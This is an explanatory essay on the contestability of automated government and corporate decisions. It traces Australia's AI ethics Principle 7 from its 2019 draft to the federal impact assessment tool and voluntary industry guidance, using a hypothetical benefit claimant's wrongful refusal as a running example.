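# Contestability in national AI ethics frameworks: Australia's seventh principle and how such principles are put into practice

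## What it takes to challenge an automated decision

Contestability is the practical ability of a person or group to challenge the use or result of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that affects them, and to have it changed if the challenge is right. People appealed against court judgments and asked government offices to reconsider decisions long before computers existed. The idea drew new attention as governments and companies began to use software in decisions about welfare payments, job applications, loans and prison sentences. In 2019 Australia made contestability one of eight voluntary principles for AI, and other governments have included it in guidelines, directives and laws. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define it as the ability to "effectively" challenge a decision. The word "effectively" matters because a right of appeal can exist on paper but be useless in practice.

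Many of the disputed systems involve no AI in the everyday sense, so Australian officials often speak of automated decision-making (ADM) instead. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal laws, defines ADM in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) as the use of a computer system to do all or part of the work of an administrative decision. The software might make the decision, recommend one to an official, write a preliminary assessment or match data from two sources. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for federal agencies, covers both programs that apply a fixed formula and machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past data.

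Suppose Nadia, a part-time office cleaner, claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which is open to people who earn less than $1,000 a fortnight. She earns $640, but her employer's payroll file lists one payment twice, so the agency's software calculates her income as $1,280 and generates a refusal letter. No official looks at the file before the letter goes out.

### Explanation, oversight, accountability and redress

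The agency could explain to Nadia that her income is over the limit and still leave her no way to dispute the decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes explaining why an organisation reached its decision from challenging whether the decision was correct. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation, but the affected person needs to direct the inquiry in a challenge.

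Some explanations direct people away from challenging a decision. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, Nadia would have received the benefit if her income had been under $1,000. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) notes that researchers mostly use such explanations for "recourse", or advice on how to get a better decision next time, which assumes that the earlier decision was sound. Nadia would learn that she should work fewer hours. Huang and Grote also consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data. Nadia's explanation accurately describes the software but does not show her the figure of $1,280.

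Human oversight means that an official supervises the system or approves what it produces. If an officer had approved Nadia's refusal in a batch of 300, that would have been oversight, but Nadia could not have initiated it, and the officer would have had no particular reason to open her file. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 public submissions on Australia's draft AI principles. In one submission, two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, argued that people need a right to human review even when a human made the final decision with a system's help.

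Accountability concerns who answers for the decision. OPC expects any law that authorises automated decisions to nominate a responsible person by position or title, typically by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. The head of the department may therefore be accountable for Nadia's refusal without ever having heard of her. Knowing who is responsible does not get her refusal reconsidered.

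Redress is a remedy for a wrong decision, such as a corrected decision, repayment or compensation. A person can receive it without a challenge if the agency notices its mistake and pays the person affected, and a challenge can succeed without leading to redress. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) places accountability and compensation at a late stage, after a challenge has exposed a mistake.

### Five things a working challenge needs

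To get her benefit, Nadia has to know that an automated system was involved, have enough reasons and data to make her case, find a way to challenge the decision before time runs out, reach a reviewer who can change the result, and receive a remedy. Each condition depends on the ones before it. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied describe a similar sequence, and Stewart's classification of failed challenges covers similar conditions.

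If Nadia doesn't know that a system was used, she reads that her claim was unsuccessful and assumes that an officer weighed it up, or that she misunderstood the rules. If she knew that software had compared her claim with a payroll file, she would know what sort of mistake to look for. Australian law already requires some notice. According to OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Administrative decisions* (2025), when the federal tribunal can review a decision, the decision-maker must notify the people it affects of the decision and of their review rights. The duty, as OPC describes it, does not include telling them that software was used. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to inform people when automated systems make decisions that materially affect their legal rights, but this is only guidance.

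Now suppose the agency mentions the software and gives income as the reason, but leaves out the figures. Nadia knows she earns less than the limit but cannot show where the agency went wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says a printout of the outcome alone is not enough. It says a statement of reasons should normally set out the findings of fact, the evidence and the avenues of appeal, with the full calculation available on request. Once Nadia sees the $1,280 figure, a payslip may be all she needs. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A payslip for $640 surely meets that test, and the agency can then check with the employer.

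Nadia does not need to understand the code, which fits Walmsley's (2020) argument in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* that people can have the means to challenge an output even when nobody can follow how the system reached it. The argument is strongest when the mistake is in an input that the person can check. If the agency had refused Nadia because a machine-learning model gave her a high fraud score, accurate payslips might not change the score. She would have to show that the model had misjudged her, which is much harder without a way to test it.

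In Stewart's set of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, 120 had reached an outcome. Challengers with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11 cases, while those with full or partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart warns that selection effects are almost certainly behind the gap. In addition, a single researcher coded every case and, in borderline ones, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. That rule would tend to move stronger cases into the group with access. The figures suggest that lack of access may be an obstacle, but they can't be used to estimate how many more people would win if agencies opened their files.

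Even with good evidence, a claimant needs a way to challenge the decision. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Many of those 230 described difficulties, often because they had no instructions on how to begin. Benefit agencies usually have a process for challenges, but the claimant has to choose the right procedure. Services Australia, which pays federal benefits, treats an explanation and a formal review as separate procedures in its staff instructions, *Request for a Subject Matter Expert (SME) explanation*. If Nadia asks only why the agency refused her, she has not applied for a review. The agency aims to finish an explanation within 14 days and a formal review within 49.

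Delay can cost Nadia money even where no deadline bars her application. According to LawRight's *Actions in Respect of Centrelink*, a legal guide to benefit disputes, if claimants apply for review more than 13 weeks after receiving notice of the decision, a win takes effect only from the day they apply. If Nadia spends twenty weeks working out what happened before applying, she can be right about her income and still lose ten payments, or $6,000.

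What a reviewer is allowed to do matters as much as having one. If a junior officer can only run the software again on the same payroll file, it will produce the same $1,280 and the same refusal. The officer needs the power to override the system's result and to consider a payslip that the system never processed. Lyons and colleagues point out that calls for "human review" often don't specify what the reviewer should do. A reviewer might check the input data, examine how the algorithm works or make an entirely new decision, and somebody has to decide which.

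Finally, suppose the reviewer agrees with Nadia and the agency apologises, but nobody corrects the payroll record. When she claims again, the software rejects her claim again. Stewart's example of this failure is a bureau that admits an error but doesn't correct its record. A proper remedy for Nadia would include a new decision, the missed payments and a corrected file. She could also claim under a federal compensation scheme for defective administration, although Services Australia cautions that compensation may not be payable where a legal right of review can fix the mistake.

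### Four routes to a reviewer

AustLII's *Challenging administrative decisions*, an online legal handbook, lists four main ways to dispute a government decision in Australia. They differ mostly in the questions the reviewer may consider and the action the reviewer may take.

In an internal review, the organisation that made the decision reconsiders it. Many of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied treated this as the practical option because the organisation is well placed to reverse its own decision, although this means it is judging itself.

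In a merits review, a new decision-maker works out the correct or preferable decision and can substitute it for the original. The Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) defines a correct decision as one made according to law, and a preferable decision as the best one on the facts where the law permits several. At federal level, the Administrative Review Tribunal conducts these reviews, taking a fresh look at facts, law and policy and accepting new information. According to the tribunal's *What we do*, it can review a decision only where legislation provides for it, so Nadia could not have gone there if a bank had refused her a loan.

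In a judicial review, a court decides whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. A judge would not normally recalculate Nadia's income, but could ask whether any statute allowed the agency to leave refusals to a computer. OPC's position is that a system making decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority. OPC adds that judicial review is not usually seen as an adequate substitute for merits review.

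An ombudsman investigates complaints about agencies and recommends what they should do, but cannot overturn or remake a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Complaints* page warns that time limits for other kinds of review keep running while a complainant waits for an answer.

### One result or the whole system

So far Nadia has disputed one result, but she might also object more broadly that the agency should not refuse anybody because of a payroll match until an officer has checked it. Her payslip is little evidence for that. She would need to know how often the match is wrong, for whom, and what the agency did to test it. Huang and Grote treat such questions separately, as "justification", because they concern everyone the system might affect, and because a model's developers and operators are responsible for showing that it is reliable. Australia's principle is wider and covers challenges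 to the use of a system as well as to its outcomes. Several submitters wanted the draft to also cover an algorithm's design and training data, but conceded that individuals would struggle to argue about either.

People can challenge a decision alone or as a group. If the same payroll fault affected 4,000 people and Nadia appealed alone and won, only she would be paid, and the others might never learn that there was anything to appeal against. A pattern of discrimination is also very hard to detect from a single refusal letter. In a collective challenge, such as a class action, many people bring a single case. Submissions favoured this partly because it costs each person less, and partly because an AI system is likely to affect people as members of a group.

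Individual challenges can reveal a wider fault, as Landau and colleagues note, but someone at the agency has to connect them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to plan for large-scale errors before they switch a system on. The options include suspending the affected decisions, remaking them one by one, and waiving them in bulk.

### Principles and requirements

A principle is a general statement of what ought to happen. Suppose Nadia's agency adopts the principle that people should have a timely way to challenge automated decisions that significantly affect them. This principle is hard to break because the agency can interpret "timely" and "significantly" for itself. It could call twenty weeks timely, and it could count a lost benefit of $600 as significant but not a lost supplement of $40. The threshold is the test for which effects count. In its submission on the Australian draft,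 the Consumer Policy Research Centre asked whether the consumer, the service or somebody else would set it.

A requirement is specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, the agency might commit to stating in every refusal letter that software produced the result and which income figure it used. It might also commit to having an officer with the power to replace the decision complete any review within 49 days. An auditor could then check a hundred files and count how often the agency failed to meet these commitments.

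In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) draw a similar distinction within the law, between a contestation "rule" and a contestation "standard". As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises it, lawmakers who write a rule fix details such as notice and timelines in advance, while those who write a standard establish only that a right to contest exists and leave the procedure to later decision-makers, public or private.

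A commitment can be specific without being binding. Services Australia's 49 days is an aim, so anyone with the records could measure the agency against it, but Nadia could not enforce it on day 50. A vaguely worded right in a statute might serve her better, since she could at least ask a court what it means.

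## How Australia made contestability one of eight AI ethics principles

The Australian government set aside money for an AI ethics framework in its 2018–19 budget. The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science then funded a discussion paper by Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), proposed eight voluntary principles. The department took public comments from 5 April to 31 May 2019 and published a revised set of eight on 7 November. Contestability came seventh in both lists, but the department changed almost every phrase in its wording.

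### The April draft

Dawson and colleagues worked from case studies, and linked one from Houston to contestability. A school district there used software to assess its teachers and fired some of them. The software was proprietary, so its workings were hidden. The teachers' union sued, and the district settled and stopped using the system. But a lawsuit is an expensive way to dispute a score, and many people have no union to bring one.

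The draft contains two versions of Principle 7. In the summary, the process for challenging an algorithm applies whenever the algorithm "impacts a person", but in the chapter that sets out the framework, it applies only when the algorithm "significantly impacts" the person. *Artificial intelligence in Australia needs to get ethical* (Schleiger, 2019), an article by two of the draft's authors, used the shorter wording. The Allens Hub, a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, quoted the longer one in its submission. Taken literally, the shorter version would require a streaming service to let users challenge its film recommendations.

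Dawson and colleagues also listed nine tools for putting the principles into practice. One was "recourse mechanisms", or ways for people harmed by an automated decision to appeal. They pointed out that European and British data protection law already gave people a chance to contest automated decisions, and argued that appeals had become more important where nobody could explain how a system reached its result. They also warned that people might demand compensation if a system proved faulty.

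The draft came closest to a checkable standard in a sample risk assessment, which included a scale for contestability. A system posed an insignificant risk if people chose to use it and could undo the result just by opting out. The risk was major if an organisation used the system widely among the public with few or no staff to handle appeals, and critical if the people affected could neither opt out nor get the outcome changed. Unless a critical consequence was rare, the draft rated the overall risk as extreme and labelled it "unacceptable". For high risks, it recommended a detailed appeals plan and extra staff.

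Nadia, the cleaner whose benefit claim failed because of a duplicated payroll entry, cannot opt out of the agency's software and still claim her benefit. Her rating on this scale would therefore depend entirely on whether she could get the refusal changed. The scale was only a crude example, but someone outside the agency could have used it to ask pointed questions. The government left it out of the final principles.

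### What submitters disagreed about

The department received more than 130 written submissions. Lyons and colleagues examined the 116 whose authors had agreed to publication. Lyons read them all, then searched them for "Principle 7" and for words such as "contest", "appeal", "redress" and "compensation". Sixty-five submissions contained at least one of these terms. Lyons labelled the relevant passages by content and grouped the labels into themes, a method called thematic analysis.

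This method is good for finding the range of opinions but not for measuring how common each one is, and the article mostly reports that "many" or "a couple of" submissions took a view. Lyons and colleagues found no clear pattern by sector. They acknowledge that most submissions came from academics and the private sector, and that vulnerable communities, which automated decisions affect disproportionately, may have different views. Co-author Tim Miller had also contributed to the University of Melbourne's submission, one of the 65.

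Submitters disagreed about whether contestability was a principle. Some thought it valuable in itself, as part of living in a democracy. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University jointly argued that it mattered only so far as it contributed to accountability.

The Gradient Institute, a Sydney research organisation, had another objection. In *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019) wanted the government to separate the values it was pursuing from the means of achieving them. They proposed wellbeing, fairness and autonomy as the values, and saw contestability as a way of exercising autonomy. A government that separated values from means could replace its appeals procedures without appearing to abandon a value. They also cautioned that a right to contest is only an opportunity, and that people with less knowledge,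 money or time will make less use of it.

Lyons and colleagues, however, suggest that an organisation will find it harder to leave out appeals if contestability has its own principle. If contestability were only one way to achieve transparency, for instance, the organisation could publish an explanation and say it had done enough. This seems right to me, but it doesn't address the inequality that worried Caetano and Simpson-Young.

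The draft offered the process only to the person affected. Several submitters wanted lawyers, government bodies or other groups to be able to act for people who could not manage a challenge themselves. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner went further and suggested letting people contest an algorithm that might affect them in the future. Under that proposal, Nadia could have objected to payroll matching before she claimed a benefit.

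Submitters also disagreed about what people should be able to challenge, and when. Microsoft thought the term "the algorithm" was too narrow and preferred "AI system". Others wanted people to be able to challenge how an organisation used a system and what part its staff played in the decision. KPMG, a consulting firm, noted that an impact could be financial, reputational or physical, which makes it hard to set a single threshold for "significant". Most submitters had in mind an appeal after the decision, but the AI Now Institute, an American research group, considered building due process into the system from the start.

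Submitters did not agree on who should hear a challenge. The Law Council of Australia proposed that people dispute a government decision first with the agency, then with an independent regulator and finally in court. For private companies, it proposed internal dispute resolution and then a regulator. Adobe warned that internal reviews could burden small businesses. Other submitters pointed to the expense of going to court and the strain on legal aid. The Australian Library and Information Association wanted a ninth principle, on independent oversight.

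Most submitters assumed that the procedures for disputing human decisions would also work for automated ones. National Australia Bank (NAB) wanted the same rules on accountability and liability for both, and the radiologists' college wanted patients to keep using existing health complaints bodies. Deakin University, however, suggested that people might need new institutions to challenge an algorithm's design. Some submitters wanted a human reviewer, but NAB said that a person who remakes a decision may introduce bias and may not reach the same result twice.

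Lyons and colleagues doubt that the familiar procedures are enough. These procedures are meant to catch human errors, and reviewers may struggle to keep up with software that makes decisions in bulk. They also wonder whether submitters preferred these procedures only because they were familiar. Whether an ordinary review is enough probably depends on the mistake. It would suit Nadia, since an officer can compare a payslip with a payroll file, but it would help much less with a fraud score that the officer could not test.

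Many submitters wanted Parliament to make the principles enforceable. The Law Council argued that without this there could be no proper contestability. The University of Melbourne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the draft's Principle 7 a one-word comment, "Support", but suggests four further principles, on consent, accessibility, enforceability and remedies. The enforceability principle would provide penalties for organisations that broke legal requirements, and the remedies principle would give people unfairly affected by AI a "cost-effective, timely and non-litigious remedy".

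### The final eight principles

In the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), the eight are, in brief:

1. Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment.
2. Human-centred values: AI systems should respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
3. Fairness: AI systems should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
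4. Privacy protection and security: AI systems should respect privacy rights and keep data secure.
5. Reliability and safety: AI systems should work reliably for their intended purpose.
6. Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
7. Contestability: people should have a timely way to challenge an AI system that has a significant impact.
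8. Accountability: those responsible for an AI system should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The government dropped the draft's principles on net benefits, doing no harm and obeying the law. Caetano and Simpson-Young had argued that a list of ethical principles should include autonomy but not obeying the law. The final list fits both suggestions, though it keeps contestability as a principle.

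Karen Andrews, then industry minister, announced in the Australian Government's *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles* that NAB, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI would test the principles. NAB, Telstra and Microsoft were also among the 65 submitters in the Lyons study.

The department said it had analysed the submissions and consulted experts from business, universities and community groups. Anna Johnston of the consultancy Salinger Privacy (2019) replied that nobody had contacted her or her co-authors about their joint submission, and dismissed the result as "motherhood statements". Her complaint was mainly about privacy. Several of the changes on contestability match submitters' requests, although this does not prove that the submissions caused them.

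Lyons and colleagues describe Australia's framework as the first, "as far as we are aware", to make contestability a principle in its own right. They also cite a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, at least 15 of which mention contestability, redress or remedy, and give two examples from 2018 that treat one of these ideas as a separate principle: a World Economic Forum white paper and the Toronto Declaration on equality in machine learning. Australia may well have been the first country to name a principle "contestability", but others had already made closely related ideas into principles.

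### Principle 7, phrase by phrase

| April 2019 draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| "an algorithm" | "an AI system" |
| "impacts a person" in the summary; "significantly impacts a person" in the main chapter | "significantly impacts a person, community, group or environment" |
| "must be an efficient process" | "should be a timely process" |
| "allow that person to challenge" | "allow people to challenge" |
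| "use or output" | "use or outcomes" |

"AI system" is broader than "algorithm" in that it can include the data and equipment around an algorithm, but it may leave out simple software. According to Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics 'trial'*, the government defined AI as technologies that work "without explicit guidance from a human being". Nadia's agency could argue that its payroll match follows rules that people wrote and so is not AI. The University of Melbourne had warned that a framework limited to AI would encourage organisations to classify their software as something else. The agency might lose the argument, because Dawson and colleagues counted automated decision systems as AI under almost the same definition. But it would have had much less basis for arguing if the principle had used the word "algorithm".

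Adding communities, groups and the environment widens the principle. Suppose a water authority uses AI to decide how much water farms may take from a river. Under the draft, a farmer could challenge her own allocation. Under the final text, damage to the river is also enough to call for a challenge process. The change from "that person" to "people" could let a residents' group use that process, though the government did not specify who may challenge a decision on the river's behalf.

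The draft's main chapter already included the word "significantly", but its summary did not, so the word narrows the principle only in comparison with the summary. Lyons and colleagues quote the summary version, so a reader who relied on their article alone would think the government had added a new threshold.

The change from "must" to "should" weakened the wording but removed no binding obligation, because the draft, like the final version, was voluntary. The difference would matter if an agency copied the sentence into its own policy or a company copied it into a contract.

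"Efficient" could describe a process that is cheap for the agency but useless to Nadia, such as an automatic reply that confirms the original decision. "Timely" focuses on how long she waits, which is better for someone missing $600 a fortnight. But a timely process can still be expensive or hard to use. The University of Melbourne had asked for a remedy that was cost-effective and did not require a lawsuit, but the principle includes neither condition.

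The last change seems to have come later. Computerworld quoted the November 2019 principle as covering a system's "use or output", but the government's page now reads "use or outcomes". In Nadia's case, the output might be the figure of $1,280, and the outcome is that she goes without the benefit. The newer word makes it harder for an agency to say that the software only supplied a number and that her complaint is about something else.

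### The official explanation

The government published three short paragraphs explaining Principle 7. They restore the draft's word "efficient" and add "accessible", which many submitters had wanted, but define neither word. For Nadia, an accessible process might mean a phone number in the refusal letter, an interpreter or no fee.

The explanation has one sentence about vulnerable people, which calls for "particular attention" to them without specifying what that should involve. An agency could claim to have followed the advice whether it paid for independent advocates or merely added a paragraph to its staff manual.

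The passage on information is more useful. It says people should have enough access to the information available to the algorithm, and to the inferences drawn from it, to make a challenge effective. Nadia would need to see the duplicated payroll entry and the $1,280 income inferred from it. The passage does not mention the system's code, training data or error rates, which she might need for a broader challenge to payroll matching. It also leaves unclear whether she should receive the information herself or a reviewer could see it on her behalf.

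The government's explanation calls for human judgment only in decisions "significantly affecting rights", a narrower group than decisions with a significant impact. A rejected job applicant, for example, may suffer a serious loss without having had any right to the job. Even where rights are at stake, the government calls for oversight that makes "appropriate use" of human judgment, but does not promise that a person will reconsider the case.

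Principles 6 and 8 fill some of the gaps in Principle 7, though an organisation that read only Principle 7 could easily miss what they add. The explanation of Principle 6 says that disclosures should include information such as the key factors in a decision. The explanation of Principle 8 says that systems with a significant impact on an individual's rights should be open to external review.

### Open questions and present status

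An agency that wanted to follow Principle 7 would still have to settle several questions for itself:

- How serious must an impact be? The explanation says only that the threshold depends on the context, impact and application of the system.
- How many days may pass before a process stops being timely?
- Who reviews the challenge, and can that person override the system?
- What does a successful challenger receive? The explanation says that knowing redress is possible is key to public trust, but promises no particular remedy.
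- What happens to an organisation that offers no process at all?

In 2019, the government held that new regulation should wait until there were "clear regulatory gaps" that the market had failed to fill. The blog post *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies*, by a submitter to the consultation, quotes this position and objects that lawmakers would be starting too late. The objection is stronger where people have no way to contest decisions, because fewer mistakes come to light and the government has less evidence that a gap exists.

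The principles are no longer as central as they were in 2019. On 21 October 2025 the Australian Government published *Guidance for AI adoption*, which sets out six practices for industry. The government's page on the principles, updated that December, uses the past tense to say that they "guided" businesses and governments, and presents the new guidance as their updated and simplified successor. *Guidance for AI adoption* nevertheless states that its six practices align with the principles, and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) reproduces Principle 7 on its website about the government's digital architecture. Principle 7 therefore remains a reference point, and following it is still voluntary.

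## How Australian agencies and companies are told to apply the principle

Federal public servants who want to use AI now encounter Principle 7 in the Australian Government's AI impact assessment tool, a form with twelve sections. Section 9 covers contestability. The DTA published a guide to the form on 1 December 2025, the same day as an updated *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. Companies instead have voluntary guidance, which the government issued in 2024 and revised in 2025.

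### Which actions section 9 covers

Section 9 concerns any administrative action that an AI system "materially influenced" and that has a legal or significant effect on somebody. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) defines these terms as follows:

- An administrative action means making a decision, exercising a power, or performing a function or duty. Refusing or failing to do any of these also counts.
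- An AI system materially influenced an action if it automated all or part of it with little or no human oversight. It also did so if it was likely to influence the action, for example by recommending a decision or supplying "substantive analysis".
- A legal effect is an effect on someone's legal status or rights, including benefits under legislation, penalties and contractual rights.
- A significant effect is an effect on someone's circumstances, behaviours, interests or choices. The examples include effects on housing, education enrolment, job opportunities, aged care, food and water.

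An agency therefore cannot avoid section 9 just by having an officer sign every decision.

Suppose the agency that refused Nadia's benefit replaces its payroll match with a machine-learning system. The system recommends whether officers should grant or refuse each claim, corrects the spelling in their letters, and sorts new claims into fast and slow queues.

The recommendations clearly fall under section 9 because a refusal is an administrative action, a recommendation counts as material influence, and Nadia loses a benefit that legislation provides. The spelling corrections fall outside it because the officer has already made the decision and a corrected typo has no effect on the payment.

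The queue is a doubtful case. Suppose the system puts Nadia in the slow queue and an officer grants her claim five weeks later than usual. The system sorts claims alone, and sorting is probably part of performing a function, but the delay may not be a significant effect. The definition literally covers any effect on her circumstances, however small. The examples suggest something more serious, so five weeks without rent money might count and two days might not. The agency has to decide, and if it decides the delay doesn't count, Nadia may never learn that there was a slow queue.

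The form also applies only to AI. If the agency had kept its old payroll match and classed it as ordinary software, it could have skipped the form. It would still have had the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, which includes a checklist for staff who design automated systems.

### Notice, review and answering for the system

When section 9 applies, the agency should tell the person that AI materially influenced the action, what review rights they have and how to use them. Mentioning AI goes beyond the ordinary duty to notify people of their review rights. The Digital Transformation Agency wants notices to be concise and not "legalistic or vague". It also allows agencies to give notice in advance, such as by asking applicants to acknowledge that AI will help assess their claims. Advance notice would be much less useful to Nadia than a sentence in the refusal letter, because she has nothing to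 dispute when she applies.

Section 9 does not mention giving people evidence, such as the $1,280 income figure in Nadia's case. Section 8, on transparency, partly makes up for this by advising agencies to consider whether they can obtain the inputs, the logic behind an individual output and the features that contributed to it. An agency that can retrieve the income figure could easily print it in the letter, but neither section advises agencies to do this.

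The agency should then give people a "timely opportunity" to challenge the action, though the guidance does not specify a number of days. It suggests internal review by another or more senior officer where legislation permits, and mentions merits review and judicial review. Agencies should also make sure that using AI does not limit the review rights people would have if a human had made the decision. This protects Nadia if she is appealing against a refusal, but it may not help her challenge her place in the queue. If no statute allows that kind of appeal, the agency would have to create its own procedure.

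Section 11, on accountability, advises agencies to consider whether the decision-maker will be able to override or disregard the AI's output, but an agency could follow this advice and still decide not to allow it. Section 9 does not address the reviewer's power to change the result.

Finally, the agency should have somebody who can answer questions about the system in a court or tribunal. This takes planning if a contractor built it, because the contractor may hold the records that an officer would need to explain why the system recommended refusing Nadia. The guidance on buying AI advises agencies to specify which records the supplier will provide. An agency that forgets to do this may find years later that nobody can answer a tribunal member's question.

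The Digital Transformation Agency says all this supplements existing administrative law. It also notes that the Attorney-General's Department is working on legislation in response to recommendation 17.1 of the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated welfare-debt scheme.

### What agencies must do, and who checks

The federal policy binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, they must check every new use of AI against a list of criteria while designing it. A use is in scope if, for example, it could cause more than insignificant harm, will materially influence administrative decisions or is designed to use personal data. Early experiments are exempt if they risk no harm and don't commit the agency to anything.

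An agency must complete an impact assessment for any in-scope use before it switches the system on. It may use its own process instead of the form if that process includes all of the form's provisions. Agencies must begin meeting this requirement by 15 December 2026 and deal with systems they already use by 30 April 2027.

The assessment is therefore mandatory, but its advice on contestability is worded as "should". An agency could record that it will not notify anybody and still have completed section 9. However, the policy also requires agencies to apply any "agreed risk treatments" before deployment. If Nadia's agency lists a new review procedure as a treatment for the risk of wrongful refusals, it must set up that procedure before using the system.

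Some agencies will never reach section 9, because the assessment can end at section 4 if an officer rates all eight risks in the first part of the form as low. Those risks include discrimination, harm to people, privacy breaches and damage to the government's reputation. They do not include the risk that people will be unable to challenge a result, although the 2019 draft of the ethics principles had a scale for rating it.

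A system that recommends refusing benefits should be rated higher than low. Officers must use the highest of the eight ratings as the overall rating, and the guidance tells them to choose the higher rating when they are unsure. But an officer who trusted the payroll data might believe that wrong refusals would be rare and easy to fix. If the officer therefore rated the system low, nobody would have to ask how Nadia could contest a wrong refusal.

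If any risk is medium or high, the agency can complete the full assessment, change the system until the risks are low, or abandon it. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, one officer carries out the assessment and another approves it. Both can come from the agency that wants the system, and the assessing officer may belong to the team that will use it. Consulting outside experts is optional.

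High-risk uses get more scrutiny. The agency must put a board or senior executive in charge, review the system at least once a year and report it to the DTA if it decides to go ahead. The reporting duty does not require the agency to get the DTA's approval.

The guidance sets no minimum standard for the answers in section 9. At the end of the form, the officer lists the medium and high risks from the first part, explains how the agency will reduce them and rates the remaining risk. A missing review procedure will appear in that summary only if the officer links it to one of the eight risks. The approving officer could still refuse to sign, but Nadia has no say in whether the answers are good enough.

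### What changed after the pilot

The Digital Transformation Agency tested an earlier version of the form, the pilot AI assurance framework, with 21 volunteer agencies between September and November 2024. On the pilot's *Contestability* page, officers answered yes, no or not applicable to two questions and explained their answers. The first was whether the agency would notify people about actions that AI had materially influenced, and the second was whether there was a "timely and accessible" way to challenge those actions.

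The same page told agencies to ensure that "no person could lose a right, privilege or entitlement" without a review process or another effective way to challenge the decision. An outsider could have checked fairly easily whether an agency met this requirement. The current guidance on section 9 does not repeat it.

In other respects the current version is broader. The Digital Transformation Agency's pilot guidance, also titled *Contestability*, covered legal or "similarly significant" effects, and its examples included the "denial" of important services. The current guidance drops "similarly" and refers to any effect on the provision of critical government services. This wording better fits Nadia's five weeks in the slow queue, since nobody denied her anything. The current guidance also adds disability and aged care to the examples and includes new advice on writing clear notices.

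A change to the risk ratings may matter more than any of these. In the pilot, officers rated each risk after counting planned safeguards. An agency could therefore have rated a system low-risk because it planned a good review process, and then skipped the questions about that process. Officers now rate the risks before counting any new safeguards.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that agencies assessed 43 uses of AI during the pilot. They stopped after the first part in 22 assessments, went further in 14, and did not specify how far they took the other 7. None of the 14 was completed in full. The DTA studied how officers coped with the form and did not assess the quality of their answers, so the pilot provides no evidence on whether anyone could successfully challenge these systems.

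Agencies returned 23 surveys, and about two-thirds said the form had identified risks that existing processes would have missed. But 43% reported difficulty with the risk ratings, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. Participants said that officers "don't know what they don't know" about AI.

Only two of the 43 uses received a high-risk rating, and the DTA concluded that the pilot had not provided strong evidence for central oversight of high-risk systems. That low count is weak evidence against central oversight, because the agencies volunteered and most tested simple systems at an early stage. The DTA itself acknowledges that officers may have rated risky systems as low-risk because they did not understand the risks, and catching that mistake is one of the main things a central body could do.

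### Voluntary guidance for companies

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) listed ten practices, or "guardrails". The seventh was to establish processes for people affected by AI systems to challenge the systems' use or outcomes. The first nine closely matched mandatory guardrails the government was then proposing.

Guardrail 7 resembles Principle 7 but omits the word "significantly". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* says organisations "must" let people contest interactions with AI as well as decisions and outcomes. Under that wording, a customer could object to having to deal with a shop's chatbot even if the chatbot had made no decision. The standard is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, but its wording for companies is stronger than that of the mandatory assessment for agencies, which says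 what they "should" do about challenges.

The government's *Guidance for AI adoption*, which updated the standard, covers contestability under the second of its six practices, on understanding impacts, rather than as a separate practice. It advises companies to create channels for people to report problems and to "challenge or question AI decisions". The channels should be stronger where impacts are more serious, and a company should be able to put things right if its system has harmed someone. It should also look for patterns in the feedback and fix systemic faults.

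The advice on remedies and patterns improves on Principle 7. If software misread the same payroll file for 4,000 loan applicants, a bank that followed the guidance would look for the other 3,999 after the first complaint. But contestability no longer has its own heading, so a manager who reads only the names of the six practices will not come across it. Lyons and colleagues had argued that a separate principle makes appeals harder to leave out.

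"Stronger" is also open to interpretation. A feedback button would probably be enough for film recommendations, while a refused home loan seems to call for an employee who can reopen the application. The guidance leaves that choice to the bank. The Australian Government's more detailed implementation guidance does make contestability part of the risk assessment. It says that if a system has a legal or significant effect on people, companies should ask whether any harm would be difficult to contest or redress, and treat a "yes" as a sign of higher risk. The federal form for agencies lists eight risks but doesn't include this question.

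Companies will soon have one binding duty related to notice. From 10 December 2026, their privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions, according to *What is ADM?* (2025) by the law firm HSF Kramer. A privacy policy describes a company's general practices, so it would not tell Nadia that software had rejected her loan application. The government has also supported a right to request meaningful information about how organisations make significant automated decisions, but it had not released the details when HSF Kramer wrote.

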